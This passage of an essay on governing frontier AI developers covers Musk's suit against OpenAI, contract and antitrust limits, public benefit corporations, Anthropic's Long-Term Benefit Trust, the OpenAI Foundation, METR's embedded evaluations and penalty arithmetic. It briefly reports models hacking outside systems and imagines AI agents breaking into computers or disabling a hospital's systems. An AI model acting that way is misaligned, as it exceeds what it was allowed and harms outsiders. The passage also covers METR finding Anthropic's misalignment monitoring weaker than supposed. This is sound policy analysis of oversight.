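Another of OpenAI's founding commitments did reach a court. Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, alleging that OpenAI had broken promises to remain a non-profit and to share its technology openly.

Musk had no signed contract. His lawyer said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025). Musk argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 added up to an express contract, meaning one stated in words. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), but let him argue that the parties' conduct implied a contract. Musk later had to choose between that claim and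 one for unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment, so the best-known attempt to enforce a developer's founding promise went to trial without a contract claim.

According to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw, Musk threatened in September 2017 to stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to the non-profit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic" about the structure. In November, Brockman wrote privately that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Notes like these may help prove fraud, which depends on what people intended when they spoke. They are much weaker evidence of a duty that would have held even if everyone had been sincere in 2017 and changed their minds in 2019.

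The other claim that reached the jury was breach of a charitable trust, which requires donated money to be used for the purpose of the gift. In California, only the attorney general could enforce such a trust until 1964. Courts there have since let people with a special interest in a trust sue to enforce it, and Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor like Musk has such an interest. The attorney general declined to join the suit, which left Musk to enforce a promise made for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he owned a competing AI company.

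On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026).

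Musk had three years to sue from when he discovered the breach, or should have discovered it. OpenAI said he knew enough for that period to begin by 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm. Musk said the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the caps on investors' profits. A company that changes gradually is hard to hold to a promise, because there may be no breach to prove at the first step and the deadline may have passed by the last.

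The verdict is weak evidence of how a court would treat a carefully written commitment. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor cannot control a non-profit's choice to convert "without a binding legal contract". Defenders of contract can take this as a reason to put such commitments in binding contracts.

### Who decides what the contract left out

Better drafting can't settle everything in advance. The economist Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for work on contracts, began with the premise that nobody can foresee everything a contract should cover. It therefore matters who holds the residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and this is usually the owner of the asset.

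The four developers' contract covers the release of "new frontier models". A developer might instead make a large update to an old model, or keep a new model inside the company and use it to speed up its own research. If the contract doesn't address these cases, the developer decides whether to go ahead, because it owns the models.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita made a similar point about OpenAI in 2024. Its founders had committed it to the public benefit "when applicable" and left the board to decide when that applied. A stricter contract might have banned particular deals, such as selling assets to for-profit firms. But no contract can specify which chief executive to hire or when to fire one, and Tallarita doubts that a company bound by enough rules to make a difference could stay at the frontier.

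Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply incomplete contract theory to AI systems themselves. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because shared norms and the law supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Contracts with AI companies also depend on customs and courts to fill their gaps, and frontier AI is too new to have many settled customs.

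Developers could appoint someone to fill the gaps in a contract. Large construction projects often have a standing board of engineers and lawyers that settles disputes while the work goes on. A similar panel could decide within weeks whether an updated model counts as new, using facts from embedded evaluators. I think this is the part of the contract view that critics most underrate.

The panel would still owe its powers to the companies that appointed it, and they could agree to dismiss it.

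### People who never signed

Like the builders with their sprinklers, the four developers could all agree to end their contract without breaking it. Hegel objected to treating the state as a contract partly because a state's members can't dissolve it at will.

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how much the parties to a contract can change its terms. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 with a right to profits of up to $20 billion. It invested another $2 billion in 2021, with profits capped at $12 billion, and agreed to invest $10 billion more in 2023. The cap on the last investment started at $60 billion and was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. The companies also amended their collaboration agreement in 2021 and 2023, according to the order on FindLaw. The parties to that agreement included OpenAI's non-profit but not the public it existed to benefit.

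Outsiders usually can't sue to enforce a contract either. If a developer's AI agents disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital might have a claim for the damage, but it couldn't sue the developer for skipping tests promised to rival developers.

Contract law offers a way to deal with both problems. The signatories can name an outsider as an intended beneficiary, who can then sue to enforce the contract. Once the beneficiary has accepted the promise or relied on it, American law generally stops the signatories from changing it without the beneficiary's consent. The four developers could give this position to a university or a public-interest group and pay its legal costs in advance. Tallarita thinks a developer's commitment becomes credible only when outsiders have both the power to enforce it and a strong incentive to do so. State attorneys general, who are usually responsible for enforcing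 non-profits' commitments, are too busy and short of staff to do so.

A contract like that would bind developers tightly, but they would have to be willing to write it, and they would choose who represented the public.

### Agreements between rivals

Competition law is a bigger obstacle to a contract than to an informal understanding. Companies that illegally restrain trade risk triple damages in either case, but the reason to have a contract is that courts can enforce it, and they will refuse to enforce an illegal one.

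American courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including bare agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Arguing that an agreement improves safety may not save it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the rule of reason leaves no room for the argument that competition itself is unreasonable. There was some reason to be suspicious of such defences. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the controls, and the carmakers settled.

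Common testing standards and warnings about security threats are therefore fairly safe subjects for an agreement. A shared limit on the pace of development is much riskier, because it looks like a limit on output.

Developers have given mixed signals about how much antitrust law hinders them. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). ABC News reported that Altman said publicly that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Yet AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request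 as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors.

Senators have also sought an antitrust exemption for AI, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect only the sharing of information about threats.

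Some lawyers think the developers are exaggerating the problem. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can already do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan. An agreement between competing firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities is the harder case, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors in November.

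Developers might try to avoid the problem by each signing a separate contract with the same outside body. Courts call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement and treat it as an agreement between the rivals if each joined on the understanding that the others would. The clause in a conditional agreement that makes it safe for a developer to sign first also puts that understanding in writing, which makes the clause the best evidence against the developer.

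An antitrust exemption would solve this, but it would only permit developers to make a contract, which they could still agree to cancel. Congress could attach conditions to the exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. A similar law for AI could protect only contracts that give an outsider the right to sue and require an agency's consent to any change.

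## The view that developers can be trusted to hold power for others

The owner of a model decides whatever a contract leaves open. People who think developers can be trusted to hold power for others accept this and try to change what the owner owes to others. If the people running a frontier developer had to use their power for everyone's benefit, even decisions that nobody foresaw might turn out tolerably well.

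### Three things people mean by trust

Trust can mean confidence in someone's character. Musk showed it when he funded OpenAI on a handshake, and President Trump appealed to it when he called the White House Accord "morally binding", as Basu reports. Such confidence may be well founded, but it is of little use once the person leaves or changes their mind.

A trustee controls property for someone else's benefit and owes that person a legal duty of loyalty. The trustee of a child's inheritance, for example, can't simply buy the child's house for himself, even at a fair price. This duty doesn't depend on his character. Trustees are the clearest example of fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to use their power for another's benefit rather than their own.

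People also trust systems. A patient lets a doctor she has never met give her an injection because she assumes that somebody has checked his training and would punish him for malpractice. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that public trust in AI has to be of this kind. Most people never choose the AI systems that affect them, and often don't notice them, so their distrust puts little market pressure on companies. The paper concludes that the public needs a working system of rules, audits and penalties whose effects people can see.

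### The case for a duty inside the company

People inside AI companies learn what their systems can do much sooner than any regulator. Ferreras argues in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025) that governments may therefore stifle useful work if they act early, but may get only the rules that the companies will accept if they wait. Car safety was easier to regulate because a car has a settled use, whereas AI developers keep revising their methods and aims.

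A duty of loyalty covers unforeseen situations better than a detailed rule does. If a developer kept a new model for its own research, a law about releases wouldn't apply, but directors with a duty to the public would still have to ask whether the project was safe and could demand an answer from the staff who knew.

Ferreras would give employees their own chamber alongside the investors' board, with a veto over the main strategic decisions and an equal say in choosing top management. Many employees signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which is some evidence that staff would use such a veto for safety. But many employees also own shares. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors,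 as the trust view recommends, but the directors still couldn't keep him out.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must in the end serve its stockholders. A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, but its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's operating company took the same legal form in 2025.

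Directors' duty to balance interests is less demanding than a trustee's duty of loyalty. A trustee must put the beneficiary first, while directors can give each interest whatever weight they think is right. A court will uphold their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake, and chose something that some person of sound judgement would approve. A board would therefore be fairly secure against legal challenges from investors if it delayed a model by six months for safety, and in most cases it would be just as secure if it released the model without the delay.

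Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance, or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, 2% would be $40 billion, which few investors could muster. The share offering will therefore let far more people sue, some of whom may care about safety. A hospital whose computers Anthropic's agents had disabled still couldn't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance unless it owned enough stock, because under Delaware law directors owe the people affected no duty on account of the public benefit.

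A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require two thirds of the votes, but since 2020 a board proposal and a simple majority have been enough. Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status the next year without announcing it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added an outside trust to choose most of the directors who do this balancing. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to be accountable when their decisions would have effects far beyond the company. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people.

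The Trust works through a class of stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits. At first Class T could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number rose to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees choose their own successors and receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They can't block the release of a model themselves, but they can remove the directors they elect and replace them if they refuse to block it.

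Four of the trustee seats are filled. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

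Critics have worried more about who can overrule the trustees. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The original terms did let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

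The share offering gives much of this power to the founders. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. Public stockholders will share the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Employees will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

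This arrangement protects Anthropic from one danger of going public, because no hedge fund can buy enough votes to punish a cautious board. But it leaves final control with people who work at the company. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. They lose this share of the vote once their group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. If Amodei is right that serious danger could be only months away, the hardest decisions may come while the founders can still overrule the trustees.

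### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that Musk had tried to prevent in court. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring, but they let it proceed in return for conditions. When OpenAI Group's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns. This duty is much closer to a trustee's loyalty than a duty to balance the two would be. The Foundation's safety and security committee can demand safeguards or halt a release. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance,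 so it can't drop these promises without their knowledge.

On paper, then, OpenAI has stronger duties than Anthropic, but the people who carry them out are less detached from the company. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board in 2025, although OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two would not, including the chair of the safety committee. The Foundation also gains when OpenAI's shares rise, so, unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has a financial reason to hesitate before halting a model. If halting a model had cut the company's value by a tenth in 2025, the Foundation would have lost about $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research.

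The safety committee also depends on what executives tell it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI won't sell shares to the public this year, according to ABC News. If it does later, the rule about safety decisions should give directors a defence against stockholders who sue over lost profits. But the Foundation will also see within minutes how much each cautious decision lowers the share price.

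| Test | Public benefit corporation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold when costly? | Directors may give up profit but seldom have to | Only if the trustees' directors will defy the founders | Its committee can halt a release, at some cost to the Foundation's own wealth |
| Who can change or end it? | The board and a majority of the votes | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI, after warning two attorneys general |
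| Who judges a breach? | A Delaware court, if stockholders sue | Mainly the trustees | The Foundation's board and the attorneys general |
| In whose name? | Stockholders, people affected and a stated public benefit | Humanity, through trustees who choose their successors | Humanity, through directors who choose their successors |

### What doctors have and developers lack

Like AI developers, doctors hold power over people who can't judge their work, and they have done so for much longer. By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked four things that make the principles work in medicine.

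Patients can trust doctors partly because both want the patient to get well, and fiduciary duties oblige the doctor to put that first. AI developers, their customers and the people their systems affect may all want different things. Public benefit corporations have changed this a little since 2019, but they don't give anyone the priority that a patient has.

Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to firmer rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt saw no comparable turning points in AI. The break-ins of July 2026 and the resignations and open letters around them might be such a turning point, though AI engineers still have varied training and no code that most of them would recognise.

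The biggest change since 2019 is in methods for turning principles into practice, Mittelstadt's third concern. AI developers lacked the ethics committees and decided cases that hospitals have, and each could interpret words like "fairness" as it liked. Developers now set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test their models against them. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to it for security specialists. These methods are hardly proven, though. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to measure further progress, and the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in its screening for chemical and biological dangers.

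Developers have made the least progress on accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies which found that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but engineers at frontier developers do not yet need a licence. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it regulates companies rather than the profession.

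### Loyal to users or to shareholders?

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe their users some of the duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. The law requires doctors and lawyers to be loyal because they learn things they could use against their clients, who can't easily check up on them. Balkin thought companies like Facebook and Google were in a similar position. Under his proposal, they could still make money from their users, but not by using what they knew to manipulate or betray them. The proposal suits chatbots at least as well, since people now confide in them about their illnesses and marriages.

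Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that such a company would have divided loyalties. Its directors already owe a duty to stockholders, and Facebook's stockholders profit when users spend longer on the site and reveal more about themselves. Doctors also have conflicts of interest, but they don't usually earn most of their income by selling advertisers access to their patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or restricting how they make money.

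Balkin answered that companies must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would override the stockholders' wishes, much as a ban on dumping waste does. He is probably right that the duty to users would prevail in court. But a company would still have a strong incentive to interpret that duty narrowly, and users would seldom know that it had.

Loyalty to users also doesn't protect everybody else, which matters more with frontier AI than with social media. A perfectly loyal AI agent might break into a stranger's computer for its user. Doctors face similar conflicts, and it took legislation to give them some duties to the public, such as reporting infectious diseases.

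### Whether anyone but a profit-maximiser can stay at the frontier

Some critics think these duties are beside the point because only companies that maximise profit can remain frontier developers. Training the best models takes so much computing power that a developer depends on investors and cloud providers, who want the highest return they can get. A company that gave up revenue for safety would have to reverse that decision or else raise less money, train weaker models and fall behind. They argue that a benevolent legal structure lasts only while it costs investors nothing, and point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and agreed within days to reinstate him.

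Anthropic's finances are the best reply. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, from investors who knew about the Trust. Stock markets don't seem to insist on control either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. (Perhaps the founders of promising companies can simply demand better terms.)

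A developer has to earn enough to pay for its next model, but that may be much less than it could earn, and it can spend the difference on caution. Anthropic may not have much to spare. Its computing commitments come to roughly $800 billion, about twelve years' revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, so it has to grow very fast to meet them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. He also concludes that it will admit embedded evaluators even if no other developer does, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Investors evidently tolerate some spending on safety, but a year's pause while rivals carried on would test that tolerance much more.

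### Inspection instead of faith

Outsiders who can see what a developer is doing don't have to rely so heavily on its character or its charter. Under Amodei's September 2026 pledge, which Altman said OpenAI would match, evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It said it couldn't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, evaluators would study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

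Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish. It can still demand redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR can tell the public whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

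METR wrote its best-known review, of 20 October, under an earlier and weaker arrangement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

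In the August report, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The "low" rating is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability offers less protection as models improve.

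In November METR published two assessments based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep rivals from learning how to speed up their own work. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing. Deeper access gave METR better grounds for its views, but readers had to take more of them on trust.

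Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR deserves no such trust because it has too few staff, works in a research centre that also hosts employees of AI labs, and acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to the companies. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote in September, before METR had published any of these three reviews, and their findings do not seem deferential to Anthropic. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, though doing so publicly would be embarrassing. And when METR reports that a model may have crossed a warning threshold, Anthropic's directors still decide whether to act.

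## The view that well-designed institutions can turn self-interest to public ends

Believers in institutional design want to arrange offices, penalties and rewards so that even directors who care only about money and standing do roughly what careful ones would do. They prefer this to depending on how dutiful a developer's directors are.

### Ambition against ambition

James Madison gave the classic statement of this view in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which defended the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and since the people who govern aren't angels either, something has to control them too. His answer was to divide power between departments and give the officials in each the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. A self-interested senator, for example, will defend the Senate's powers because they are also his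 own. Madison thought rival interests could make up for "the defect of better motives" in private affairs as well as public ones.

When two children share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, so a greedy cutter makes the slices equal. United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* suggests treating AI developers as the cutters. They would disclose their models' risks and propose ways of testing them, and a regulator would pick the strictest test. But the method works with cake because the chooser can see both slices. A developer that expects the regulator to pick the strictest test has a reason to leave strict tests off the list, and a regulator that doesn't know the model well can't tell what is missing.

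### How lenders came to trust the Crown

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and made his lenders agree to an extension. Several more extensions followed, with no interest paid. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the money in 1628.

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) use loans like this one to show why a king's concern for his reputation doesn't keep him honest. A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay, but one who may lose his throne in a war cares much more about this year's army than about future loans. A decisive lead in AI would tempt a developer to break its commitments in much the same way.

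Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and North and Weingast argue that this changed the Crown's incentives rather than its character. The king now needed Parliament's consent to alter taxes or the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent him money. He could no longer dismiss judges at will. From 1694 he borrowed through the new Bank of England. If he had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a default would have cut off his current as well as his future funds.

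The king also had reasons to accept this. Parliament had overthrown two kings within living memory, and it gave William enough revenue to fight France. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing, because everyone who could break it does better by keeping it. It allowed the Crown to make a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the promisor can't easily go back on it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Yet interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

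Historians still argue about how much of this the new institutions caused. Sussman and Yafeh (2004), in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that British interest rates moved in step with Dutch ones. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends a narrower version of the claim. After 1688 Parliament granted most taxes for short periods, so the king had to keep asking it to renew them. Cox calculates that Parliament could threaten to cut off about 7% of the Crown's yearly income under James II and 69% under William, with income counted for less the longer Parliament would have to wait to stop it.

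Parliament also audited the king's spending more often after 1688, but Cox thinks the audits would have been a waste of effort without this power to punish him. An evaluator inside a frontier developer can audit the company but can't cut off its money. Perhaps the nearest equivalent to a short-term tax would be a licence to sell frontier models that lapsed every year unless a public body renewed it.

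North and Weingast also point out that the Crown's opponents forced the new institutions on it, often violently.

### Constitutions that companies write for themselves

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of what it calls Claude's constitution, a statement of the values it wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) admires the document but says it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. Hall says much the same about OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles.

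Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, an absolute monarch who favoured religious tolerance and the abolition of torture. Frederick's subjects benefited while he lived, but nothing obliged his successors to share his views. Hall takes from Madison the rule that power must be divided, and from North and Weingast the rule that limits must be self-enforcing.

As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven members to prevent a company, a government or an AI system from becoming a dictator. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety tests and internal deliberations. The board, or a petition from employees, could delay any release for 90 days while independent reviewers examined it. If Anthropic feared falling behind competitors, it could promise to accept the board once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted similar ones.

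Anthropic's embedded evaluators now have much of the access that Hall wanted, but they can't delay anything. Hall hopes that developers will go further because limits on their power would attract staff and trust, as limits on the Crown attracted lenders. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because lenders could refuse to lend to a king they didn't trust, whereas investors have invested heavily in Anthropic even though no outside board can hold back its models. Engineers may be harder to please than investors, and developers still need them.

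### What a penalty has to be

A developer with no conscience will keep a rule if breaking it costs at least as much as it brings in. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the chance that somebody detects it, and S the penalty. The rule then deters the developer when

p × S ≥ G.

In the repeated race between two developers, a developer that broke a pact to slow down raised its payoff by 2, or by 17 if racing alone brought a decisive lead. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 4 to offset the smaller gain and 34 to offset the larger one.

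This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on false reports in supply chains, also works out the case in which a cheat loses the gain when caught. The penalty then need only be (1 − p) × G / p, because the cheat collects G only if it escapes.

| Chance of detection | Gain of 2, kept | Gain of 2, lost | Gain of 17, kept | Gain of 17, lost |
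|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 170 | 153 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 34 | 17 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 |

Stopping a release before it happens is therefore worth more than fining the developer afterwards, especially when inspectors are good at their job.

Weak detection is often the real problem when fines fail to deter companies, though legislators like to raise the fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with penalties taken from Indian data protection law. A company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance, or skip it and risk a fine of 2.5 billion and another 1 billion in reputational losses. Complying is cheaper on average if the yearly chance of a breach that the regulator catches and punishes is above about 3%. An underfunded regulator may not reach even that rate, in which case large fines won't deter companies.

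An agreement can also deter cheating without being safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pact between two countries to hold back AI, in which a 32% chance of catching a secret breach is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But a country that miscalculates and cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected. By the paper's formula, cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much inspection.

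### Firms that can't pay, and firms that have already won

A penalty can't take more than a developer has. Suppose a release that breached the rules would bring a developer 17 in market position, which no court can seize, and its other assets come to 15. Even certain detection wouldn't deter it, because it would gain 17 and lose at most 15. If inspectors could stop the release, so that the developer gained nothing, and also fine it 15, a detection rate of about 53% would be enough to deter it.

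Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it couldn't pay for all the harm it might do. Frontier developers could easily be judgment-proof. Amodei's botnet would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic, which is unusually rich, has $131 billion. If Anthropic had a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year, but it could expect to pay only about $1.3 billion.

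One remedy is to make developers buy insurance. The insurer would charge roughly the full $5 billion, or less if the developer took precautions, so the developer would pay for the risk every year rather than only after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law would have to require this insurance, since no firm would choose to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Insurers would also have to guess at the price, because frontier AI hasn't yet caused disasters often enough for them to calculate it.

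A firm that has already won the market is even harder to constrain. Hall argues that a developer with a decisive advantage might outthink its regulators and shape public opinion, in which case an ordinary fine would mean little to it. The limits must therefore be in place before any developer has that capability. Three proposals try to set such limits in advance, all written by people who have worked for the developers.

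### Regulators that developers hire

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from the premise that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI well, while the companies that have this knowledge have no public mandate. Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar who was then affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every developer must buy supervision from a licensed regulator of its choice, and can switch to another. The regulator writes the detailed rules, watches for breaches and imposes fines. Since a lax regulator would lose its licence, Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and ingenuity rather than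 leniency. They mainly want to draw private money and talent into inventing better tools for supervision, something they think governments are bad at.

The scheme suits an industry with many firms. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies couldn't support a competitive market of regulators. Five developers could perhaps support two or three regulators, but each regulator would then depend on one or two clients and would hesitate to fine them.

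Outcomes are also hard to measure when the one that matters is a rare catastrophe. A government can count car accidents every month. But suppose a good regulator keeps the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand, and a lax one lets it rise to one in a hundred. The lax regulator still has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe. The government would therefore have to judge it on its methods, which is the technical work the scheme was meant to let the government avoid.

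Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, describe a more recent version of this approach that uses licensed "independent verification organisations". A bill in Ohio would give developers a reason to submit to one, because courts would then presume that they had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. The presumption would also lower what developers can expect to pay after an accident, so a lax verifier would leave the public worse off than no verifier.

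### A standards body that the industry pays for

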